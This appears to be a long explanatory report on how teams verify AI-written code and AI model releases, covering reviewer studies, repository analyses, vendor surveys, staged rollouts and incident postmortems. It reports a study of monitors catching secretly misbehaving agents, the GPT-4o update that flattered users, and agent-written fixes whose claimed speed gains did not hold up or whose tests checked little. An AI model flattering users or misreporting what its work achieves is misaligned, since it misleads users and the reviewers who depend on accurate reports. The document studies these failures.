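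Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 28 developers repairing short pieces of code. The developers were poor at recognising machine-written code unaided. When the researchers told them which code a model had written, they searched and checked more and made better repairs, but their mental workload also rose. Jarmak doubts that such labels keep their effect where nearly every change carries one. JetBrains estimates that agents now write close to half of professional developers' code, which puts many teams near that point.

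The evidence on time pressure comes from medicine, where Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found that pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong AI suggestions more often, but made more severe errors when they did. Programmers may react differently, but the finding is a reason to measure the severity of the faults a rushed team lets through as well as their number.

A high volume of changes has a similar effect, because it leaves less time to review each one. An engineer with four hours a day for reviews can spend 20 minutes on each of 12 changes, but only 4 minutes on each of 60. Kale and colleagues (2025) tested one response, in which automatic monitors read everything and send people only selected cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detected about 15% more misbehavior than spreading human attention over every case. The agents in the test were secretly misbehaving, so the figure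 may not carry over to ordinary bugs.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when few changes are faulty. Suppose 5 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a monitor flags 3 of them. It will also flag about 10 of the 995 good changes. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 10 of the 13 flagged changes may start to skim later ones.

As Jarmak points out, nearly all of this research predates agents that edit many files over a long run, and hardly anyone has tested whether the findings apply to such agents. None of these experiments measured the share of faults that a colleague would find in a large AI-written change. The shop could estimate its own rate by seeding faults in changes awaiting review and removing them before release. If reviewers found 28 of 40, their detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 84%. That would be precise enough to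 distinguish a good review process from one that catches a third of the faults.

### A model as the reviewer

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports detection rates for three Claude models that reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to a second, stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels.

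Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. It could read the bug report and the code and run its own tests, but it could not see the scoring tests or search the internet. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so the study does not measure judgement of style.

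| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
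| | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

The models caught more wrong patches at higher effort. At high effort, Opus caught 13 that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught. Nearly all of that gain came between low and medium effort. The two smaller models kept improving up to high effort, but only the Opus comparison was preregistered, and the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed statistical significance. Even at the best setting, the model accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

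Opus at medium effort cost twelve times as much as Haiku at high effort but rejected only two more of the 55 wrong patches, 29 compared with 27. Both models rejected 22 of the same wrong patches, so rejecting a patch whenever either model did would have caught 34, five more than Opus alone. It might also have blocked up to six correct patches. The three models come from one developer, so a reviewer from another company might overlap less.

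A reviewer of this kind improves a stream of patches only modestly. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. Of those 1,000 patches, Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of the wrong ones and 785 of the 833 correct ones, so 91% of the accepted patches would be correct, up from 83% before review. The development team would also have to deal with about 48 correct patches that were rejected.

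These figures depend on labels that may be too strict. According to a model that later classified the patches labelled wrong, the bug report clearly required what the failing test checked in only 6 cases and did not in 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those 6, but 6 is too few to show that it reviews clear-cut faults well. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the results are no longer enough to establish that high effort beats low for any of the models.

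In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model reviewer had described the defect that made the patch wrong. It may have treated the defect, perhaps correctly, as outside the scope of the request. Teams that use a model reviewer should therefore have someone read its comments even on the changes it approves.

Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training. For 38 of 67 bug reports, it could reproduce every new line of the fix from the report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fixes it had fully memorized, compared with 27% for the others. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or those issues may have been harder. Opus has no memorized fixes for the shop's private code, so results there could differ in either direction.

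Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses a model to review each change before release, and Zhang is a member of the same project. Wang declares no competing interests. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the paper. It also judged which patches really had to be different to satisfy the bug reports. The three human researchers reviewed the analysis and the text. The finding that no setting is a strong gate is easier to believe because it does not obviously benefit a company that sells one. The judgements about the doubtful patches deserve more caution, because a model may dismiss the same problems it missed as a reviewer.

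The two studies do not show whether people are stricter reviewers than models, because neither gave the same patches to both. The maintainers turned down 32% of merged human patches and Opus rejected 6% of correct ones, but the maintainers also judged style and design. A team would need a comparison on the same patches before replacing one kind of reviewer with the other. When Opus repeated 20 reviews, it gave the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats the true rate of reversals could be as high as 16%. A consistent reviewer also overlooks the same problems each time, so running the same model again would add little.

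### What a human gate needs

A human reviewer makes the process safer only if they can find a fault and act on it. Jarmak takes four conditions from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer can stop or change the action, has access to the evidence, is free to exercise judgement, and intends to do the job. The second condition also requires competence, since logs and code are no use to a reviewer who can't read them. A software team could test each condition.

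| The reviewer needs | How the shop's gate could fail | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the release | A script merges the change whatever the reviewer clicks | Reject a harmless change and see whether it goes out |
| Evidence, and the skill to read it | The support manager sees the replies but not the payment records | Ask which record supports the verdict |
| Time and freedom to judge | The system approves anything left unread for an hour | Count the approvals that came by default or within seconds |
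| The intention to look for this fault | The reviewer checks tone and assumes that somebody else checks amounts | Seed a wrong amount |

Gates do fail these tests. Jarmak audited one of her own approval queues and found that scripts could bypass it. Another of her systems was supposed to block code changes until somebody had reproduced the bug, but it stopped enforcing the rule when a program it relied on was missing. Outside software, Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Code reviewers are better placed because they can see the exact change, run it and delay the merge.

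Jarmak grades the evidence for each of her recommendations and finds only directional support for human gates, meaning that the sources favour them but don't measure how much harm they prevent. That is thin evidence, given that many teams treat these gates as their main safeguard. The missing measurements don't show that the gates are useless, though, and METR's maintainers objected to bugs that the tests had missed.

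### Review for other reasons

Engineers who want to keep human review can argue that it does more than find faults. If the refund code pays a thousand customers twice, someone at the shop has to understand the code, and someone has to answer for releasing it. A model reviewer could catch every bug and still leave the shop with a payment system that no employee understands. The warning function in FrontierCode illustrates why this matters, because its fault harms nobody until a person has to change the code.

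This seems right to me as a description of what a team needs, but it

 supports human review only where the reviewer actually reads the change. Somebody who approves 60 changes a day at four minutes each may remember little about any of them. The experiments above recorded verdicts, repairs and errors, and none tested what reviewers knew afterwards. The shop could find out cheaply by asking a reviewer, a week after an approval, to explain what the change did and where to look if it failed.

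The argument from accountability has a similar condition. Jarmak, drawing on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), argues that responsibility should match a person's ability to control the outcome. An engineer who had no time to read a change, or no way to stop it, could not have prevented the double payments, and having that engineer approve the change only determines who gets blamed. If the shop wants someone to answer for its refund code, it has to give that person fewer changes to review. It could have a model read every change first and waive human review where a failure would do little harm. The engineer could then spend the four hours on code that moves money.

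## What code repositories and surveys of teams show

Teams facing a release deadline may run these checks less carefully than researchers do in an experiment, or skip them. Public code repositories and surveys give some idea of what teams do in practice.

Three studies from 2026 use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. A *pull request* is a proposed change that a project's maintainers discuss and then merge or close. The studies share much of their data, so they are not independent. The pull requests date mostly from 2025, when agents were weaker. All three studies concern AI-written code, not software that contains an AI model.

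### Test files that check very little

A pull request can include a test file whose tests don't check the new code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test-file patches from 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Each patch consists of everything one pull request changed in one test file. A program searched the added lines for *assertions*, the statements that make a test pass or fail, and sorted the patches into eight categories.

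| Strength | What the added lines check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nothing | Run `amount_owed` and ignore the result |
| Weak | That a result exists | The refund amount is not empty |
| Weak | A true-or-false result | `may_refund(days=31)` is false |
| Weak | Calls to a stand-in for another program | The code called a fake payment service once |
| Weak | A match with a saved output | The refund email is the same as last month's |
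| Strong | A specific value | The refund is $68 |
| Strong | An error, a type or the presence of an item | A negative price causes an error |
| Strong | At least two of the strong kinds | The refund is $68, and a negative price causes an error |

The program put 80.2% of the patches in the weak categories. A further 11.3% checked a specific value, 5.7% combined strong kinds of checks, and the remaining 3% or so checked errors, types or the presence of items.

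This kind of count can mislabel a useful test because the program classifies a check by its form, not its purpose. If `may_refund` can only return true or false, checking that it returns false on day 31 is as thorough as a test can be, but it counts as weak. Checking that the code called the payment service exactly once also counts as weak, although it is the right test for software that has paid customers twice. The program also examined only the changed lines, so it can miss new tests in the many files where one assertion runs through a list of inputs and expected outputs. An agent that adds a row to such a list for an opened box on day 45 has written a good test without adding an assertion.

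A test can also count as strong when it is wrong, such as one that requires an $80 refund on day 31 even though the policy allows no refunds after day 30.

Banik and colleagues checked the program against 384 patches that two of them had labelled by hand, and it chose the same category for 86.7%. This shows that the program finds the patterns reliably, but not that the weak tests were useless, because the people used the same categories. Counting the stand-in and saved-output categories as strong would change the total by less than a percentage point. Changes to existing files are a bigger problem, so the researchers also reported results for new files, where the program could read the whole file. The strong share there ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so the 80.2% mostly describes one product in one year. The study also did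 not measure tests written by people, who may write plenty of weak ones too.

The researchers recommend an automatic warning when a new test file contains no assertions, which is the easiest way to use this result. Planting faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them would show more about how well the tests work, but it takes longer.

### Merged fixes that did not help

Performance fixes are easier to check than most changes, because anyone can time the program before and after. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Maintainers had merged 57% of those they had decided on. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark.

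The researchers rebuilt 30 merged fixes and ran the old and new versions on the same task at three sizes, running each version 12 times per size. They counted a fix as delivered if, at the largest size, it reduced the time or resources the task used by a statistically significant margin of at least 5% and matched any improvement the agent had claimed. Eighteen fixes met this standard. Three helped less than claimed, six brought no significant gain, and three made the program slower or more wasteful.

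In 28 cases, the accompanying tests also ran on the old code, and in 17 of these they passed there. Such a test gives no reason to believe in the improvement. In Bayesian terms, a passing test changes the odds that a fix works by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | the fix works) / P(pass | the fix does nothing)

A fix that does nothing doesn't change the program's performance. If the old code passes the test, the probability of passing is about 1 whether or not the fix works, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also about 1, and the maintainer learns nothing about the program's speed from the test.

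One test for the build tool Rsbuild required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code needed about 0.04 milliseconds, so it would have passed even if it had been 2,000 times slower. An agent working on the scheduling program Cal.com added a better test. It reported cutting a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and set the test's limit at 2 seconds. By those figures, the old code would fail, but the new code would still pass if a later change made it 20 times slower.

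The 17 tests may still have been useful. Most of the 30 fixes came with tests of the program's behaviour rather than its speed, and such tests should pass both before and after a fix, because they check that the fix hasn't broken anything. But they often missed such problems. When Qi and colleagues generated more tests for the changed lines, they found that 14 of the 30 fixes altered the program's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. One concerned a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the fix, a blocked client could get through again once more than 1,024 clients were active.

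Nine failures in 30 is a rough estimate. The researchers picked fixes they could build and run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains easily disappear. They warn that the true rate may be lower. Even a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%.

Tests also seem to have had little influence on merge decisions. Maintainers accepted 55% of the fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not. The project's past merge rate for agents' pull requests mattered far more. Maintainers accepted 33% of the performance fixes in projects where that rate had been at most 40%, and 84% in projects where it had been over 90%.

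### Why other fixes went unmerged

Maintainers who merge fixes that do nothing may also reject fixes that work. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix a fault. Maintainers merged 65% and closed 26% without merging them, and the rest were still open. Two of the researchers read 326 of the closed pull requests and recorded the main reason each was not merged.

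The most common reason for closing a fix without merging it, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failing tests accounted for 18.1%, and a wrong or incomplete fix for 15.3%. Another 9.2% closed automatically after a period of inactivity, and 4.6% never got a review. More than a third of the closed fixes therefore went unmerged for reasons that don't indicate their quality, so unmerged status is poor evidence of bad code.

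If the sample is representative, failing tests stopped about 5% of all the agents' fixes, and reviewers who found the fix wrong or incomplete stopped another 4%. These figures exclude any faults that an agent found by running the tests and repaired before opening the pull request, and any that both the tests and the reviewers missed.

Codex was involved in 50 of the 59 pull requests closed for failing tests. More detailed comparisons between agents are risky because Alam and colleagues list 108 reasons for the closure of 91 Codex pull requests, although each pull request was supposed to have only one.

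### Surveys on shipping AI-written code

Surveys reach private companies, whose repositories outsiders cannot read. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that 81% of engineering leaders had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the figure comes from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a debugging company.

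Other vendors have paid for similar work, which appears in Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) and Sauce Labs' *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026). Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey by the publication LeadDev that CodeRabbit sponsored.

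| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident or outage "linked to" AI coding tools in six months |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% of organisations have had an "AI-related production incident" |
| New Relic | Monitoring of live software | 200 US technology decision-makers | 78% report more incidents |
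| Lightrun | Debugging of live software | 200 reliability and operations leaders | 43% of AI-written code needs manual debugging in production |
| CodeRabbit | AI code review | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe | 47% rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote |
| Sauce Labs | Software testing | 400 US executives and engineering leaders | 83% run production code that is more than 10% AI-generated |

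Each of the six sponsors sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes. This probably affected which questions the pollsters asked, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The wording matters more, because "linked to" could mean that an AI-written line caused the outage, or only that somebody had used an AI tool on the same part of the program. "AI-related" is broader still and could include a failure at a company that provides a chatbot. Undo's figure covers six months, whereas Qodo's headline gives no period, so the 81% and the 89% do not measure the same thing.

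Neither figure shows that AI-written code fails more often than other code. Suppose a company has five incidents in six months, AI tools wrote 30% of its changes, and those changes fail as often as the rest. The chance that at least one incident involves an AI-written change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Undo's 81% is about what one would expect if the tools had no effect on quality.

New Relic's 78% figure has a similar weakness. In the CodeRabbit survey, half of respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%. If the failure rate per change stayed the same, incidents would rise by at least 25% too. New Relic also surveyed only people at companies that already use AI in software engineering, so it had no comparison group.

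Lightrun's 43% is harder to believe. IT Brief UK reports that this code had already passed quality checks or a trial environment. Few companies could have measured such a share, so it is better read as an impression. The same applies to Undo's survey estimate that 35% of AI-written code reaches production before the team fully understands it.

The surveys on shipping untested code have similar problems. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026) covers a report by Tricentis, another testing vendor, in which 60% of organisations shipped untested code, down from 63% a year earlier. In 2026, 32% said they did so knowingly, mainly because their leaders put speed first. "Untested" could mean that nobody ran the program, or that the team skipped one set of tests before a deadline.

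Headlines can seem to contradict each other. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reported in June that 35% of teams would not ship AI-generated code because they could not assess the risk. In November, Cawley (2026) published *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. A team that lets an agent write its internal reports but not its payment system could truthfully give either answer.

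### Teams with a model in their product

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study of teams whose products contain a language model, surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 teams in depth. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the results, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents. Only a quarter of the 20 teams had a benchmark set of selected tasks with expected outputs. The others used user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. In the survey, 39% compared their agent with the older software or the employees it was meant to replace.

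*AlphaEval* (2026) reports that, of 27 companies that sell AI products, seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating the product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that a model update improved anything. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) report that a study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey replies, found that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft has many engineers, so a lack of resources cannot be the whole explanation.

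Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build such products, including software engineers, designers and marketing staff. Many relied on what they called vibe checks, trying some inputs and judging the outputs by feel. The researchers defend this as a necessary adaptation to language models, and their defence is reasonable for some qualities. A team at Google that tried to evaluate AI-generated podcasts found that ratings captured humour badly, because whether a joke works depends so much on context.

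Informal trials are much worse at finding uncommon faults. Somebody who tries ten messages has about a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects 3% of messages.

These figures count teams that measure quality, whether or not a bad score would stop a release. Van der Maden and colleagues describe one reason that results go unused: people could see that the product was failing, but could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was the cause. This seriously hinders improving a product but is less of an obstacle to blocking a bad release, since the shop can keep its old assistant without knowing why the new one is worse. The shop does have to decide in advance what "worse" means, which the seven companies without criteria had not done.

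### Where the answers match the records

Surveys and repository records both suggest that people often check AI-written code lightly. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a code-checking company, in which 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Qi and colleagues found 209 performance fixes that the person running the agent had merged within an hour, and 97% of these had no written comment from anyone. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, merged one of them, a 19-line change, after four minutes. It was supposed to save the result of a calculation for reuse but never did. A lack of comments does not prove that nobody read a change, and the owner had time to read 19 lines, but still missed the error.

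The records also support the finding that agents review other agents' work. On the crewAI project, 220 of 283 agent-written pull requests had a review comment posted from a maintainer's account that opened with a note that a crew of AI agents had written the comment. Counting comments from that account as human review would overestimate how much people had reviewed.

The survey and repository findings clash on automated checks. In Qodo's *AI Coding Paradox Report*, 21% of organisations had no automated gates for AI-written code, which implies that nearly four in five had some. Yet most of the test patches on GitHub contained only weak checks. Companies may test more thoroughly than open-source projects, but both results could also be true of the same team, because its gate may run every test on every change while the tests check very little. Asking the team which bad release its gate last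 stopped might reveal this, but asking only whether it has a gate will not.

### Why neither kind of evidence measures prevention

Comparing failures between teams that use a check and teams that don't is not a reliable way to measure the check's effect, because teams choose where to check. Suppose an online shop adds a second reviewer only for payment code, where 10% of changes would otherwise fail, and the reviewer catches half of the failures. Checked changes then fail 5% of the time. If changes to the rest of the website fail 2% of the time, changes with a second reviewer will fail more than twice as often as those without one.

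Banik and colleagues found that maintainers merged 59.7% of the pull requests that combined strong kinds of check and 72.6% of those with only weak tests. But the first group added about four times as much code and belonged to more popular projects. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the result reversed, and stronger tests were associated with a higher chance of merging, roughly 75% instead of 70%. The adjustment covered only the differences they could measure.

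Surveys also may not show which event came first. A company that reports both an outage and a strict gate may have introduced the gate because of the outage.

A team could get better evidence by choosing at random which changes receive an extra check and counting failures in both groups. This takes many changes, because failures are fairly rare. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% with the usual 80% power, the team would need about 2,300 changes in each group, which would take more than four years at 20 changes a week.

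## Incidents in releases that had passed their checks

Few teams can run a four-year experiment on their own checks, but teams can study releases that went wrong elsewhere. A good incident report lists the checks that ran, their results, the failure that followed and how people noticed it.

Failures get through in four main ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How it could happen at the refund shop | What would help |
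|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured it | The assistant agrees with whatever customers say about the policy, and no case tests for this | New cases for that behaviour |
| The team measured it on the wrong cases or labels | The labels come from employees who refused anyone who wrote angrily | Cases and labels that match real use |
| The team saw signs of it and released anyway | The support manager disliked the replies, but the score had gone up | A decision beforehand about who can stop a release, and on what evidence |
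| It arose after the check | Somebody uploads a page about a holiday returns offer | Checks on the live system |

### Releasing in stages

Even a good gate cannot show how real customers will respond to a new version. A staged release finds out gradually, while the old version is still available. The shop could do it like this:

1. In *shadow running*, the new assistant receives a copy of every real message, but customers see only the old assistant's replies. The shop compares the two. The new assistant has to use a fake payment tool, or some customers would get their money twice.
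2. The new assistant then handles one conversation in a hundred. Engineers call the customers who get it the canary group.
3. In a comparison trial, or *A/B test*, software assigns customers to the old or new assistant at random. The shop compares complaints, ratings and repeat contacts.
4. From the second step on, an automatic rule brings back the old version if a measurement passes a set limit.

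Shadow running is the safest stage, but it tests only one reply at a time. The customer sees and responds to only the old assistant's replies, so the shop can't see how a conversation with the new one would have gone.

A canary group limits the damage and reveals common faults quickly. If the shop has 2,000 conversations a day, sending 1% of them to the new assistant for two days gives 40 conversations. A fault that wrongly refuses one customer in five would affect about eight of them. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear, since there is a 96% chance that all 40 conversations would be free of it. Faults with delayed effects also get through, because two days is too short to see whether customers stop shopping there.

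Faults that please people are even harder to detect. A shop assistant program that refunds everybody will get better ratings and fewer complaints than the old one, so it wins the comparison trial and never triggers the automatic rollback. The shop would find out from its accounts. Rolling back would then stop further losses but wouldn't recover the refunds already paid.

The choice of early users matters too. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses before others got access. This order makes sense for a model with strong hacking abilities, but business use reveals little about how the model would respond to someone asking for personal advice.

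### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

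The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the OpenAI experts who talked to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The lack of a test for this written requirement was a gap in verification as well as validation.

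OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The case fits two of the four causes, since nobody had measured the fault directly and the company overruled the people who had noticed something.

The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against this fault. In training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The A/B test measured the same kind of feedback, along with preferences and usage. When a team trains a model to win approval, it can't use a trial that measures approval to find out whether the training went too far.

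OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Google's engineers described this kind of entanglement in 2015, in much smaller systems.

It is harder to say whether overruling the experts was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often the experts had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, blocking every update they doubted would have stopped many good releases.

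The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If the company had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, most users would never have received it, though a smaller group might have taken longer to produce a clear signal.

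Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

### A sepsis warning scored against the wrong labels

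Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is much simpler than a language model, but its history is unusually well documented because outside researchers have tested it repeatedly.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations. It measured the *area under the curve*, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without sepsis. Random scoring would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially less than the company had reported.

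A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that in the study the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so per 1,000 hospitalisations the model would catch roughly 23 of 70 cases and raise about 170 false alarms.

Epic had tested the model before release, but used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A larger test with the same labels would have had the same error.

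In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that another likely reason is the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate in a test but come too late to help.

Hospitals could have found these problems by testing the tool on their own patients, but they commonly install such tools without that testing. One hospital's result would not have shown how well the tool worked at the others. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

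Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one silently scored the same patients, the reverse of the usual shadow run. The new version did better in all four systems, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

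The comparison may slightly favour the live version. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis. Running both versions silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. The study also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they met the criteria within an hour of arriving and did not yet have the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score. Catching 60% of the remaining patients means catching about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis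 patients.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after its poor results appeared. Wong and colleagues did not study either version's effect on deaths, so these accuracy figures do not directly measure harm.

### Three bugs between the model and its users

A model can pass its evaluations and then give worse answers because of faults in the infrastructure that serves it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025. The company had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers had done spot checks, and new versions had gone to canary groups first. None of these checks revealed the problem, which Anthropic found because users kept complaining.

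The earliest bug, on August 5, at first sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% at the worst hour. The change had nothing to do with the model, so there seemed to be no reason to test the model again.

Suppose that misrouted requests succeeded 70% of the time and the others 90%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would take over half a million cases per version. If 16% were affected, the rate would fall by 3.2 points, and about 1,600 cases would be enough. The affected requests all went to one type of server. A team would have to suspect that the type of server mattered before it scored those short requests separately, but it would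 then see the full 20-point fall, which takes only about 60 cases to detect.

Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. Some users therefore repeatedly got bad results while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

Another bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A rewrite of the code that chooses Claude's next word exposed the third bug. Engineers had installed a workaround for a related fault in December 2024 and removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper error: the operation that finds the most likely next words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the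 same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes one faulty line may notice the error message and fix the line, and the run will then pass a test that scores only the final result. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

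Anthropic began deploying a routing fix on September 4 and finished the rollout on its own platforms by September 16, six weeks after the bug appeared. The company developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. Continuous evaluation addresses the cause most directly, because it tests the live servers as well as the model.

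### Changes that reach everybody at once

Staged release works only if the dangerous change goes through the stages. Willison, a programmer who collects companies' reports on their outages, quotes several in which the change bypassed the stages. None of these companies attributed its outage to a model's behaviour, but AI products depend on the same kinds of system.

On May 29, 2025, Google Cloud added new code for checking customers' quotas and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because nothing triggered the faulty part of the code. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, rather than region by region, and the code crashed in every region.

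Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by its bot detection system. Cloudflare's network then sent the file to every machine, where it exceeded a size limit and made the software fail. Cloudflare normally tries changes on its employees, then on some free customers, and then on a canary group. Before an outage in 2019, it had skipped most of this gradual rollout for new firewall rules because it wanted them to stop attacks as fast as possible.

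Some faults also depend on scale. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a monitoring service that made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the same control system. Each request used more resources on a larger cluster, so a trial on a small one would have shown no problem. The damage was not visible immediately because services kept running on stored network addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes. A rollout that proceeds after ten minutes without errors can miss such a fault even on a large cluster.

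At the refund shop, a new returns page works like Google's policy data. It reaches every conversation as soon as somebody uploads it, even if the assistant took two weeks to release. The shop could put documents through the same stages as a new prompt, but correcting a wrong page would then take longer.

### Outages blamed on AI-written code

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents within a week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute about the cause. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and somebody deleted that reference before a meeting about the incidents.

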